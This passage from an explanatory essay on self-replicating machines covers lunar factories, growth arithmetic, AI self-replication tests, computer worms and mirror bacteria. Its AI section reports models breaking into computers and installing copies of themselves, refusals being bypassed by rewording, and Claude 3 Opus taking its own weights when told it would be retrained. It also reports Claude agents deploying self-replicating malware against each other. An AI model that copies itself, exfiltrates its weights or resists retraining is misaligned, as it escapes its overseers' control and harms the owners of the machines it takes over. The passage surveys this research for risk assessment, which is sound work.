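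Measuring closure by weight makes such a factory look more independent than it is, because chips weigh very little but control everything else. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making ordinary transistors on the Moon is not feasible and proposes vacuum tubes, an older and much bulkier kind of electronics. A replicator might therefore work without modern chips, but it would be slower and heavier. Vacuum tubes also suit the Moon partly because it already has a vacuum, which a machine on Earth would have to create.

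The study's growth forecast also needs care. It states that output could reach about a million tons a year in just ten years. With ordinary doubling, its own table gives only 512 factories and 51,200 tons a year by then. The larger figure assumes that all existing factories cooperate on each new one, so that N factories need only 1/N of a year to build the next. The time taken is then

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N,

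which gives 12,367 factories after ten years. This would require thousands of factories to divide up a single construction job without any delay. The table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time, so even this optimistic case takes twenty years on the calendar.

Crowding could slow growth further, as it would for microscopic replicators, because only the factories at the edge would have room to build another. The team thought that transport through the complex could keep the inner factories supplied, but this would take more work as the complex grew.

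*Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later plan, proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, rather than starting with a complete replicator. People on Earth would operate the machines at first, and each generation of equipment would make a larger share of the next. This route to closure seems more believable because it does not require every machine to work from the start, but it relies on human help for many years.

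### Desert machines

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of self-replicating robots on Earth. As Freitas and Merkle summarize the plan, the robots, called auxons, would use desert soil, air and sunlight, and most would be 10 to 30 centimeters long. Some would scrape up dirt and carry it to electric ovens, which would separate out the ten most common elements. Others would turn those elements into solar panels and more robots. The population would double every three to six months. In *Robot Build Thyself*, Bass (1995) imagines solar panels stretching for hundreds of miles across a former missile range in New Mexico.

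Lackner and Wendt's design comes closest to a free-living replicator among large machines. It uses only ten common elements, so it would not have to dig up huge quantities of soil for a little copper. But Lackner and Wendt did not say what the robots would be made of or show that those elements could supply every part, including the chips. The ovens would run at up to 2,300°C, and the designers admitted that hydrogen, which could explode in air, would probably leak from them.

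Even a working colony would be fairly easy to contain. The robots would run only on an electrified ceramic track, which other robots would have to build before the colony could expand. A robot that left the track would lose power, and a bulldozer could break the track. Anyone who wanted auxons to survive in the wild would have to redesign them.

In their survey, Freitas and Merkle also compare replicators by size and suggest that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. They put the auxons at about 20 kilograms, with a replication time of four and a half months. The rule is a very loose guide to how quickly a real machine would copy itself. The large machines on their chart are only designs, and NASA's engineers picked the one-year replication time for their lunar factory. The chart also includes a proposed 443-ton space probe that is only about four times as heavy as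 the lunar factory but would take 54 years to replicate, more than fifty times as long.

### Twenty-four doublings

Suppose that a 100-tonne system keeps doubling until it weighs as much as all the steel the world makes in a year, roughly 1.9 billion tonnes. The number of doublings is

log₂(1,900,000,000 / 100) ≈ 24.

This takes 24 years if the system doubles once a year, and two years if it doubles once a month. In the monthly case, its rate of production passes the steel industry's a few months before the two years are up.

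If the system has 95 percent closure by weight, other suppliers still have to provide the remaining 5 percent of every copy.

| Doubling | New machinery | Parts from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 10th | 51,200 tonnes | 2,560 tonnes |
| 20th | 52 million tonnes | 2.6 million tonnes |
| 24th | 839 million tonnes | 42 million tonnes |

The first copy needs about a truckload of parts, but the last doubling needs 42 million tonnes of them. Some of those parts would be chips, and the world's chipmakers use only something like 15,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year. Even if chips made up a tiny proportion of the total mass, they would exhaust that supply.

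Growth stops being exponential when suppliers cannot keep up. If they can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, the system can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year, however large it becomes. If it doubled every year, it would reach that limit in the ninth year. Raising closure from 95 to 99 percent would allow only two or three more doublings. People could therefore stop even a nearly complete replicator by cutting off its suppliers.

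With complete closure, the danger would depend on the doubling time. Factories the size of NASA's would cover about 190,000 square kilometers after 24 doublings, nearly the area of Nebraska, and ten more doublings would be enough to cover all the land on Earth. People would have about a decade to respond during those last ten doublings if the factories doubled yearly, but less than a year if they doubled monthly. Either is much longer than the few minutes of warning that Freitas's fastest microscopic replicators might give.

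### Robots in today's robot factories

Robots have helped to make robots for more than forty years. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would build other robots with only 100 human supervisors. The company expected sales of $70 million in the first year. The plant did not lead to runaway growth, because the robots did only part of the work. Other companies and their employees still supplied the metals, electronics and most of the machinery.

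In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots were made worldwide in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
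| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms do more of the work in robot factories than any other type of robot, yet their numbers grow the slowest. These doubling times measure growth in robot purchases, so they are little help in estimating how quickly robots could copy themselves if demand were unlimited. The rapid growth in humanoids is also weak evidence of future growth, because it started from a few hundred machines and most of today's buyers want them for research or publicity, as they cannot yet do much useful work.

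A factory's announced capacity can be far above its actual production. The American company Agility Robotics aims to build 10,000 humanoid robots a year at its RoboFab factory, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently builds 150 to 500. The company plans to employ 500 people there, so the factory is far from running without human workers.

Gears currently limit the production of humanoid robots more than motors do. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world's entire supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, while the supply of servo motors would be enough for more than four million. Reducer makers can expand production because reducers need neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chips. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not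 a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. That would be a huge increase, but the estimate assumes that human managers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out the effect of robots building more robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter later.

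### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, a group in Oxford that studies the effects of advanced AI, call that effect an industrial explosion. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. In 2025, Davidson and Rose Hadshar had roughly estimated that AI directing human workers might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, that robot factories might then double about once a year, and that atomically precise manufacturing might eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

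The yearly estimate is much better supported than the weekly one, which relies on molecular machines that nobody can yet build. Existing technology might be enough for yearly doubling if AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the most careful case for it. He uses the US government's records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the buildings and equipment each industry owned. Von Neumann also worked out how to find the fastest growth rate of an economy that makes all its own inputs. In the usual notation, the calculation looks for the largest g that satisfies

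x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the output of each industry, Ax is the material and energy used up in production, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. If an economy had equipment worth one year's output, and 70 percent of that output remained after it replaced used-up materials and energy and worn-out equipment, it could grow at 70 percent a year, compounded continuously, and double in about twelve months.

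Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there is little point in building more factories without workers to staff them. If factories could also build robot workers, owners could reinvest nearly everything. Even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

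American fighter plane production in the Second World War provides some historical support. According to Denain and Rivière, it grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. But aircraft makers could take over car factories and draw workers and metal from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy has to grow. The American synthetic rubber industry is a closer comparison because it started with almost nothing. It took four years to build, even with wartime money.

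Binder argues that mining would not hold the economy back. There are enough minerals for a far larger economy, he says, and mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly matter. This argument is good on cost but weaker on delay. A large new mine often takes more than a decade to open, and factories cannot use its ore until then. Robots might dig faster and governments might shorten the permit process, but the 1 percent figure does not show how much time this would save.

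Energy would probably slow early growth more. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If people also chose not to burn coal and gas, the economy would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

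Some jobs might not be automated at first. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for 95 percent closure. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so the remaining tasks would become a bottleneck in less than ten years. Binder expects engineers to have automated them by then. That is plausible for jobs that need only skill, but less certain for jobs that the law reserves for people.

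Growth could also be faster than yearly doubling. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, suggests that builders in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A building that lasts fifty years is a poor investment if a flimsier one costs half as much and the economy will be a thousand times larger in a decade. Cheaper buildings would reduce B in the equation and so raise the growth rate.

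These objections don't rule out a machine economy that doubles every year or two, provided that AI and robots become able to do nearly all the work. But such an economy would achieve closure by containing everything a modern industrial country does, including mines, refineries and chip plants. *Realization*, a chapter of NASA's study, observes that industrial societies already replicate themselves, with people as part of the system. It also judges self-replicating factories "possibly even undesirable" on Earth, for social and ecological reasons.

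An economy like this could do enormous damage to the living world as it spread, by taking land, using water and giving off heat. But it could not start unnoticed in a forest and grow from there, as gray goo might. The minimum size of a free-living robot colony depends on the smallest set of machines that can make all its own parts. The NASA team wrote in the early 1980s that nobody knew how large that set would be, and nobody has yet built a self-sufficient set of any size.

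## What tests and incidents show about AI software that copies itself

Researchers have tested AI self-replication only in software. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs it. To act on a computer, it also needs an agent framework, which lets it issue commands and read the results. A working copy requires all three, plus a computer with enough memory.

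AI software that copies itself supplies its own control but relies on people for hardware and power. Tests of it can show how well AI systems can copy themselves and whether they will do so. These tests provide no evidence about finding materials and energy in the wild or manufacturing parts, which would be most of the work for a free-living replicator.

To spread without help, an AI system would have to obtain computing power, obtain its own weights, get a copy running, and keep its copies running when people try to remove them.

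### The first tests

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already running on. In ten tries each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times. Neither model refused. In some failed attempts, Llama started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's language model, and in one run a system shut down its own model by mistake.

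The test made self-copying very easy. The agent started in the folder that held its own files, the computer had room for two models, and nobody tried to stop it, so it only had to copy files and start a program. Ten tries are too few to measure a success rate well, and Llama's true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. Pan and colleagues also got a system to copy itself before a shutdown, but they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate.

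The UK government's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into smaller tasks in RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep their access to the computer it ran on. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

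Scores on separate tasks make replication look easier than it is, because a replicator has to complete all of them. If four steps each succeed 60 percent of the time, all four succeed in sequence only 13 percent of the time. Some scores also allow repeated attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 evaluations with ten attempts at each. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts could reach 50 percent on that measure. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but on a guarded network any of them might alert someone.

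In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative." Of the two studies they had, they counted a later one by Pan's group as evidence for it and RepliBench as evidence against it. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so their rating leaves out the first tests that combined breaking into computers with self-copying.

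### Breaking in and making a copy

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade ran those tests in 2026. They told an agent to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model and its framework there, then gave it no further help. The target had one simple security flaw and no other defences. It also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

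| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

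The refusals offer little protection, because rewording the request often got around them and anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals away.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The weights of Claude and GPT stay on their companies' computers, so those agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the company that guards them, a step this test left out. Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real security flaws and escaped from a closed test environment but did not transfer its weights, according to Air and colleagues' summary of the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2026.

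Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but much better at getting the copy to run. These results fit the institute's finding that models were weak at installing copies in 2025, and suggest that they soon improved.

The copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each step exploited a different security flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third, even though the researchers restarted each stage from a copy that had worked. At those rates, if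 every copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three stages.

Copies could spread even with a low success rate if they could keep trying. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. At a 6 percent success rate, that takes about 17 attempts. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. By these figures, the copies would multiply for as long as they could find suitable targets.

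### Finding computers to run on

Targets might be hard to find. The researchers gave their agents the address of each one, but outside a test, a replicator would have to search for poorly defended computers with the expensive graphics chips that large models need. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to real-world spread. File size could be another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that moving such large files around a monitored network would look suspicious.

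One way around the shortage is to share the powerful computers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe building an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The worm runs its AI model on powerful machines it has captured, and copies on weaker machines can use the model there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 computers, the worm copied itself to 20 of them on average and reached as many as seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. But the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and defenders could stop the worm by repairing the flaws or dividing the network into sealed-off parts.

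Another way is to use a smaller model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, studied replication on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps in replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

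Such a replicator might take days to double its numbers. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become a million in two months, which is slow for a worm. However, there would be no central point from which someone could shut off all the copies.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran outside the devices. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the simplified tests left out some security steps. The critics are right that no television box has yet replicated itself, and the warning is a forecast. Claude's rise from 6 to 81 percent between models released nine months apart is a reason to take the forecast seriously, though it is weaker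 evidence about models small enough to run on a television box.

### Whether models replicate unasked

In all these tests, people told the models to replicate. A criminal could do the same, so a model could be dangerous even if it never replicated without being told to. As of its report, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Researchers have found situations in which AI models try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk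 Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which agents run a service while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. Attempts in such tests are hard to interpret, because a human engineer would also start more copies of a failing service.

According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic tested how agents behave toward one another by giving three copies of Claude the same shared program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Anthropic had designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use.

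The malware was a weapon in a dispute over work, so the case is little evidence of whether Claude has a goal of multiplying. But it may be the most relevant result for physical machines, because an AI system in charge of equipment might release a replicator to help with an assigned task, whether or not it had a general reason to spread.

AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024, and dropped it from the list of triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies therefore have less need to determine whether a model can replicate before they release it, just as outside researchers are getting their first end-to-end successes.

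### Worms that got loose

The least tested of the four abilities is surviving people's attempts to remove the copies. Nobody was defending Air and colleagues' targets, and Guan and colleagues did not design their worm to hide. Older computer worms had no intelligence, but they spread through the real internet while people tried to stop them.

| Worm | Spread | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet, in roughly a day | Programmers shared repairs within days |
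| Slammer (2003) | About 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and repaired their servers |
| Conficker (2008) | Millions of computers over several months | Companies cut off its sources of instructions, but infected machines remained for years |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days | A researcher registered a web address that worked as an off switch |

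The Morris worm was an accident of the kind Joy feared. Robert Morris, a graduate student, included a check to keep the worm from infecting the same computer repeatedly, but made it ignore the check one time in seven in case administrators faked an infection to keep it out. This was far too often, and so many copies accumulated that computers slowed to a halt.

Runaway copying became more than the nuisance Joy had thought it was as hospitals and shipping companies came to depend on networks, though no worm has come close to threatening human survival. WannaCry forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments say the Russian military aimed NotPetya at Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

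Slammer was the fastest. The number of infected servers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and at that rate it would have reached 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It took several times as long because the worm's own traffic clogged the network. Slammer was only 376 bytes long. Qwen3.5-122B is about 300 million times larger, so an AI worm that carries its model with it would spread much more slowly. An AI worm might be harder to stop, though. Slammer relied on a single flaw that had had a patch for six months, while Guan and colleagues' worm could choose a different attack for each computer.

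People contained these worms largely because they controlled the computers the worms ran on and could repair, restart or disconnect them. Brown and Duguid emphasized this kind of control over a replicator's environment. Nobody can repair or disconnect a forest, so a free-living replicator might be harder to get rid of than any worm. It would also spread much less easily. Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds reflects how quickly it could send 376 bytes to existing servers, so it doesn't show how fast a machine could multiply outdoors.

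## What nature shows: living replicators and the silent sky

Bacteria are microscopic, free-living replicators that have been multiplying in the natural environment for more than three billion years. Their history is a record of what replicators can do to a planet and what stops them.

### The bacteria that changed the air

Cyanobacteria use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. The air held almost no oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when this waste began to build up. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It probably also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the Earth warm, which may have helped bring on a long ice age.

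The doubling time of a cell was almost no guide to how fast cyanobacteria would change the planet. A cyanobacterium weighs very roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kg. After 102 days of unchecked daily doubling, the descendants of one cell would match Freitas's figure for the weight of all living things. Yet oxygen did not come close to its present level until some two billion years after it first built up. Shortages of phosphorus and other nutrients limited how fast the cells multiplied, and iron and volcanic gases reacted with much of the oxygen the cells made.

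Gray goo might not have to wait so long for scarce elements, because it would eat living things, which already contain them in concentrated form. The cyanobacteria did their damage without eating other organisms, so a replicator with a poisonous waste product could be deadly even if it never converted much of the biosphere into copies of itself.

### Species in new places

People have moved thousands of species around the world, and most had little effect where they arrived. *The Varying Success of Invaders* (Williamson and Fitter, 1996) proposed a rough "tens rule": about one imported species in ten turns up in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, which is about one import in a thousand. Vertebrates succeed more often than the rule predicts. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer,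 2005) found that about half of the vertebrates introduced from one continent to the other established themselves, and about half of those then spread.

Invasive species can do severe damage, especially where the native species have never met anything similar. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 established alien species in a 2023 assessment, about 3,500 of them harmful. *Islands*, a review of invasions, reports that invaders contributed to 86 percent of the extinctions of species found only on islands. But no invader has come close to replacing all other life.

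Joy compared a self-copying robot to a rabbit, and the rabbit invasion of Australia shows how fast a replicator can spread. Ships brought rabbits there repeatedly from 1788 onward without starting an invasion. Then in 1859 a landowner near Melbourne received 24 rabbits from England, some of them caught in the wild. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves et al., 2022) traces the invasion to this shipment and suggests that it succeeded because of the rabbits' wild ancestry, since most earlier arrivals had been tame. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometers a year and crossed the continent in roughly 50 years. By 1950 there were around 600 million, fewer than 25 doublings from the original 24. The government then released a virus that killed most of them within a few years, though the survivors' descendants became more resistant.

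The tame rabbits are probably the better model for an early replicator that escapes by accident. They could reproduce well, and much of what they needed grew around them, but they lacked some of the abilities of wild animals. Seventy years of failed introductions would have seemed reassuring in 1858, but the history shows that a long run of harmless escapes proves little about the next one.

### Engineered microbes outdoors

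Freitas and Merkle found humanity's long experience with replicators reassuring, noting that people rely on yeast for beer and, since 1982, on engineered bacteria for insulin. However, these microbes mostly work in tanks, where people feed them. The few that companies and researchers have deliberately released are more informative.

In 1987 researchers in California sprayed strawberries and potatoes with bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps frost form. The bacteria lived on the treated plants for a while but did not take over the surrounding area. In 1996 a team at Oak Ridge in Tennessee put bacteria that glow when they digest certain pollutants into large containers of outdoor soil. The bacteria survived throughout the nearly two-year trial, but their numbers fell. Farmers now treat millions of acres of American corn with gene-edited bacteria that supply nitrogen, and they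 buy a fresh dose each season. None of these releases is known to have started an invasion.

An engineered microbe usually starts at a disadvantage to its wild neighbors. Making an extra substance takes energy that they can use for growth, and a strain raised on rich laboratory food may have lost abilities it needs in soil. For this reason, fears about engineered microbes have sometimes gone far beyond the evidence. In a laboratory experiment published in 1999, wheat died in sandy soil that contained bacteria engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. Campaigners told a New Zealand inquiry that such bacteria could have wiped out land plants, but the experiment had not shown that the bacteria could spread or compete with ordinary soil microbes.

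The record of releasing engineered microbes is fairly thin, partly because regulators have been cautious. Freitas and Merkle quote an account in which worries about "mutant bacteria" kept an engineered oil-eating microbe from being used on spills, and natural strains cleaned up the oil instead. The releases that went ahead involved organisms chosen to be harmless. They are good evidence that engineering does not make a microbe invasive by accident, but hardly any evidence about how a microbe designed to spread would behave.

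### Mirror bacteria

Wild bacteria multiply slowly, on average, because food runs short, rivals take it or release poisons, and viruses and larger microbes kill many of the cells that do grow. By a common estimate, viruses alone kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes, by weight, every day. A machine made of diamond-like carbon would escape some of these checks, because nothing has evolved to infect or digest it. Biologists now worry about a living thing that would escape some of them too.

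Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, would use the opposite forms throughout. Their internal chemistry should work equally well, but much of it would not fit the chemistry of anything around them.

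In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They recommended that nobody make such bacteria. Most of them had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had considered creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal.

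They argue that mirror bacteria could cause infections because immune systems would respond poorly to them. Receptors on the body's cells fit particular bacterial molecules as a right hand fits a right glove, and they would mostly fail to fit the mirror versions. Immune cells later cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to other cells, but the enzymes that do the cutting work badly on mirror proteins. Bacteria slip through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time. The body normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might stay and multiply.

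Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare this with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill 40 percent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably impair more parts at once. Cooper signed the original warning, and Sweere works for a fund set up to address the risk, but they also note that some immune defences do not depend on handedness. The tools that ordinary germs use to invade the body would probably fail in mirror form too, so the danger would come from steady, unchecked growth. Critics add that bacterial sugars are less uniform in their handedness than proteins, so a whole mirror cell might provoke a stronger immune response than a mirror protein.

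Outdoors, the viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, because its machinery could not read their genes, and microbes that swallowed the cell would have trouble digesting it. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which a piece of mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted about a day. This shows that mirror molecules resist decay, but a living cell also has to eat and survive cold and drying.

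| Check on growth | Mirror bacteria | A free-living machine |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | Would escape them | Would escape them |
| Microbes that eat bacteria | Would probably escape most | Would probably escape most |
| Poisons released by rivals | Would resist many | Would probably resist most |
| Shortage of food | Worse than for ordinary bacteria | Depends on what it can process |
| Cold, drying and sunlight | Much the same as for ordinary bacteria | Depends on the design |

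The main disadvantage of mirror bacteria is that most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them to use as food. Some simpler nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these to support growth. It is harder to say whether mirror bacteria could get enough of them while competing with other organisms.

### Eating badly and dying slowly

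Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), worked out when a newcomer could succeed. In their simplest model, ordinary microbes and mirror microbes compete for one scarce nutrient. Let N be the number of ordinary microbes and Z the amount of the nutrient that is free. Then

dN/dt = N(αₙZ − δₙ),

where αₙ measures how well they take up the nutrient and δₙ is their death rate. They multiply until births only just replace deaths, which leaves Z = δₙ/αₙ. A few mirror microbes, with uptake αₘ and death rate δₘ, can then increase only if

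αₘ/δₘ > αₙ/δₙ.

A newcomer that takes up the nutrient a fifth as well can therefore still win, provided that it dies less than a fifth as often. Nothing in this condition depends on handedness, so it should apply equally to a machine competing with microbes for a scarce element. It therefore counts against Richard Jones's view that gray goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is. (A machine that ate the bacteria would not be limited to what they left behind, so it would need a different model.)

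In a fuller model, dead cells return their material to the environment, some of it in forms with handedness and some without. If mirror bacteria died as often as ordinary ones, a small release would always fail. In one set of simulations, Pla-Mauri and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the recycled material has no handedness and that mirror bacteria can use ordinary handed food half as well as ordinary bacteria can. With those values, a small release can succeed only if the mirror bacteria's death rate is below 55 percent of the ordinary rate. By the same formula, the limit would fall to 10 percent if they could not use ordinary handed food at all.

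Escaping viruses and predators could plausibly get a microbe below 55 percent, since these cause a large share of deaths in the sea, but getting below 10 percent would be much harder. The outcome therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured for a mirror cell and that the model cannot supply. The team seems to have become less confident. In May 2026 the abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* called widespread establishment "highly unlikely," but the version posted at the end of June used the weaker phrase "might face severe limitations." A large release could also succeed where a small one fails, because dead mirror cells would become food for the rest.

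Cooper and Sweere add that mirror bacteria would evolve. They would be surrounded from the first day by food they could barely use, so any mutant that used it better would have a large advantage. Ordinary microbes would face little selection pressure to evolve the ability to eat mirror bacteria until these were already common. Early failure is therefore less reassuring if there are many introductions, as there were with the rabbits.

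Experts still disagree about the threat from mirror life. At a September 2025 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants noted a wide range of views about the threat and a lack of the evidence needed to assess it. They listed survival outdoors and vulnerability to predators among the open questions. United Nations University carries a scientific advisory brief that calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high." *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one expert who does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara that making one would take an enormous leap and that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria could compete outside controlled conditions.

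Researchers are still far from creating mirror life, which is a reason to expect delay but does not affect how bad a release would be. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could be 10 to 30 years away, and two signatories of the 2024 warning give the same range in Think Global Health. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists want research to stop well before anyone creates a living mirror cell.

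Mirror bacteria are a more credible danger than gray goo because ordinary bacteria are already a complete working design. The ways they feed, repair and copy themselves should work equally well with mirror-image molecules.

### Would evolution have found gray goo already?

One of the more persuasive arguments against gray goo is that billions of years of evolution have not produced a microbe that ate the biosphere. Natural selection would favor a microbe that could eat everything, because it would leave more descendants than its rivals, at least until the food ran out. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) estimates that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth, so there have been many chances for one to evolve.

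That is strong evidence about replicators that resemble existing cells. If a few mutations could turn a soil bacterium into gray goo, it would almost certainly have happened long ago. The same evidence also suggests that being able to eat everything has disadvantages. A cell that can digest wood, beetles and seaweed has to build the enzymes for all three, so a specialist that lives only on wood can usually grow faster there.

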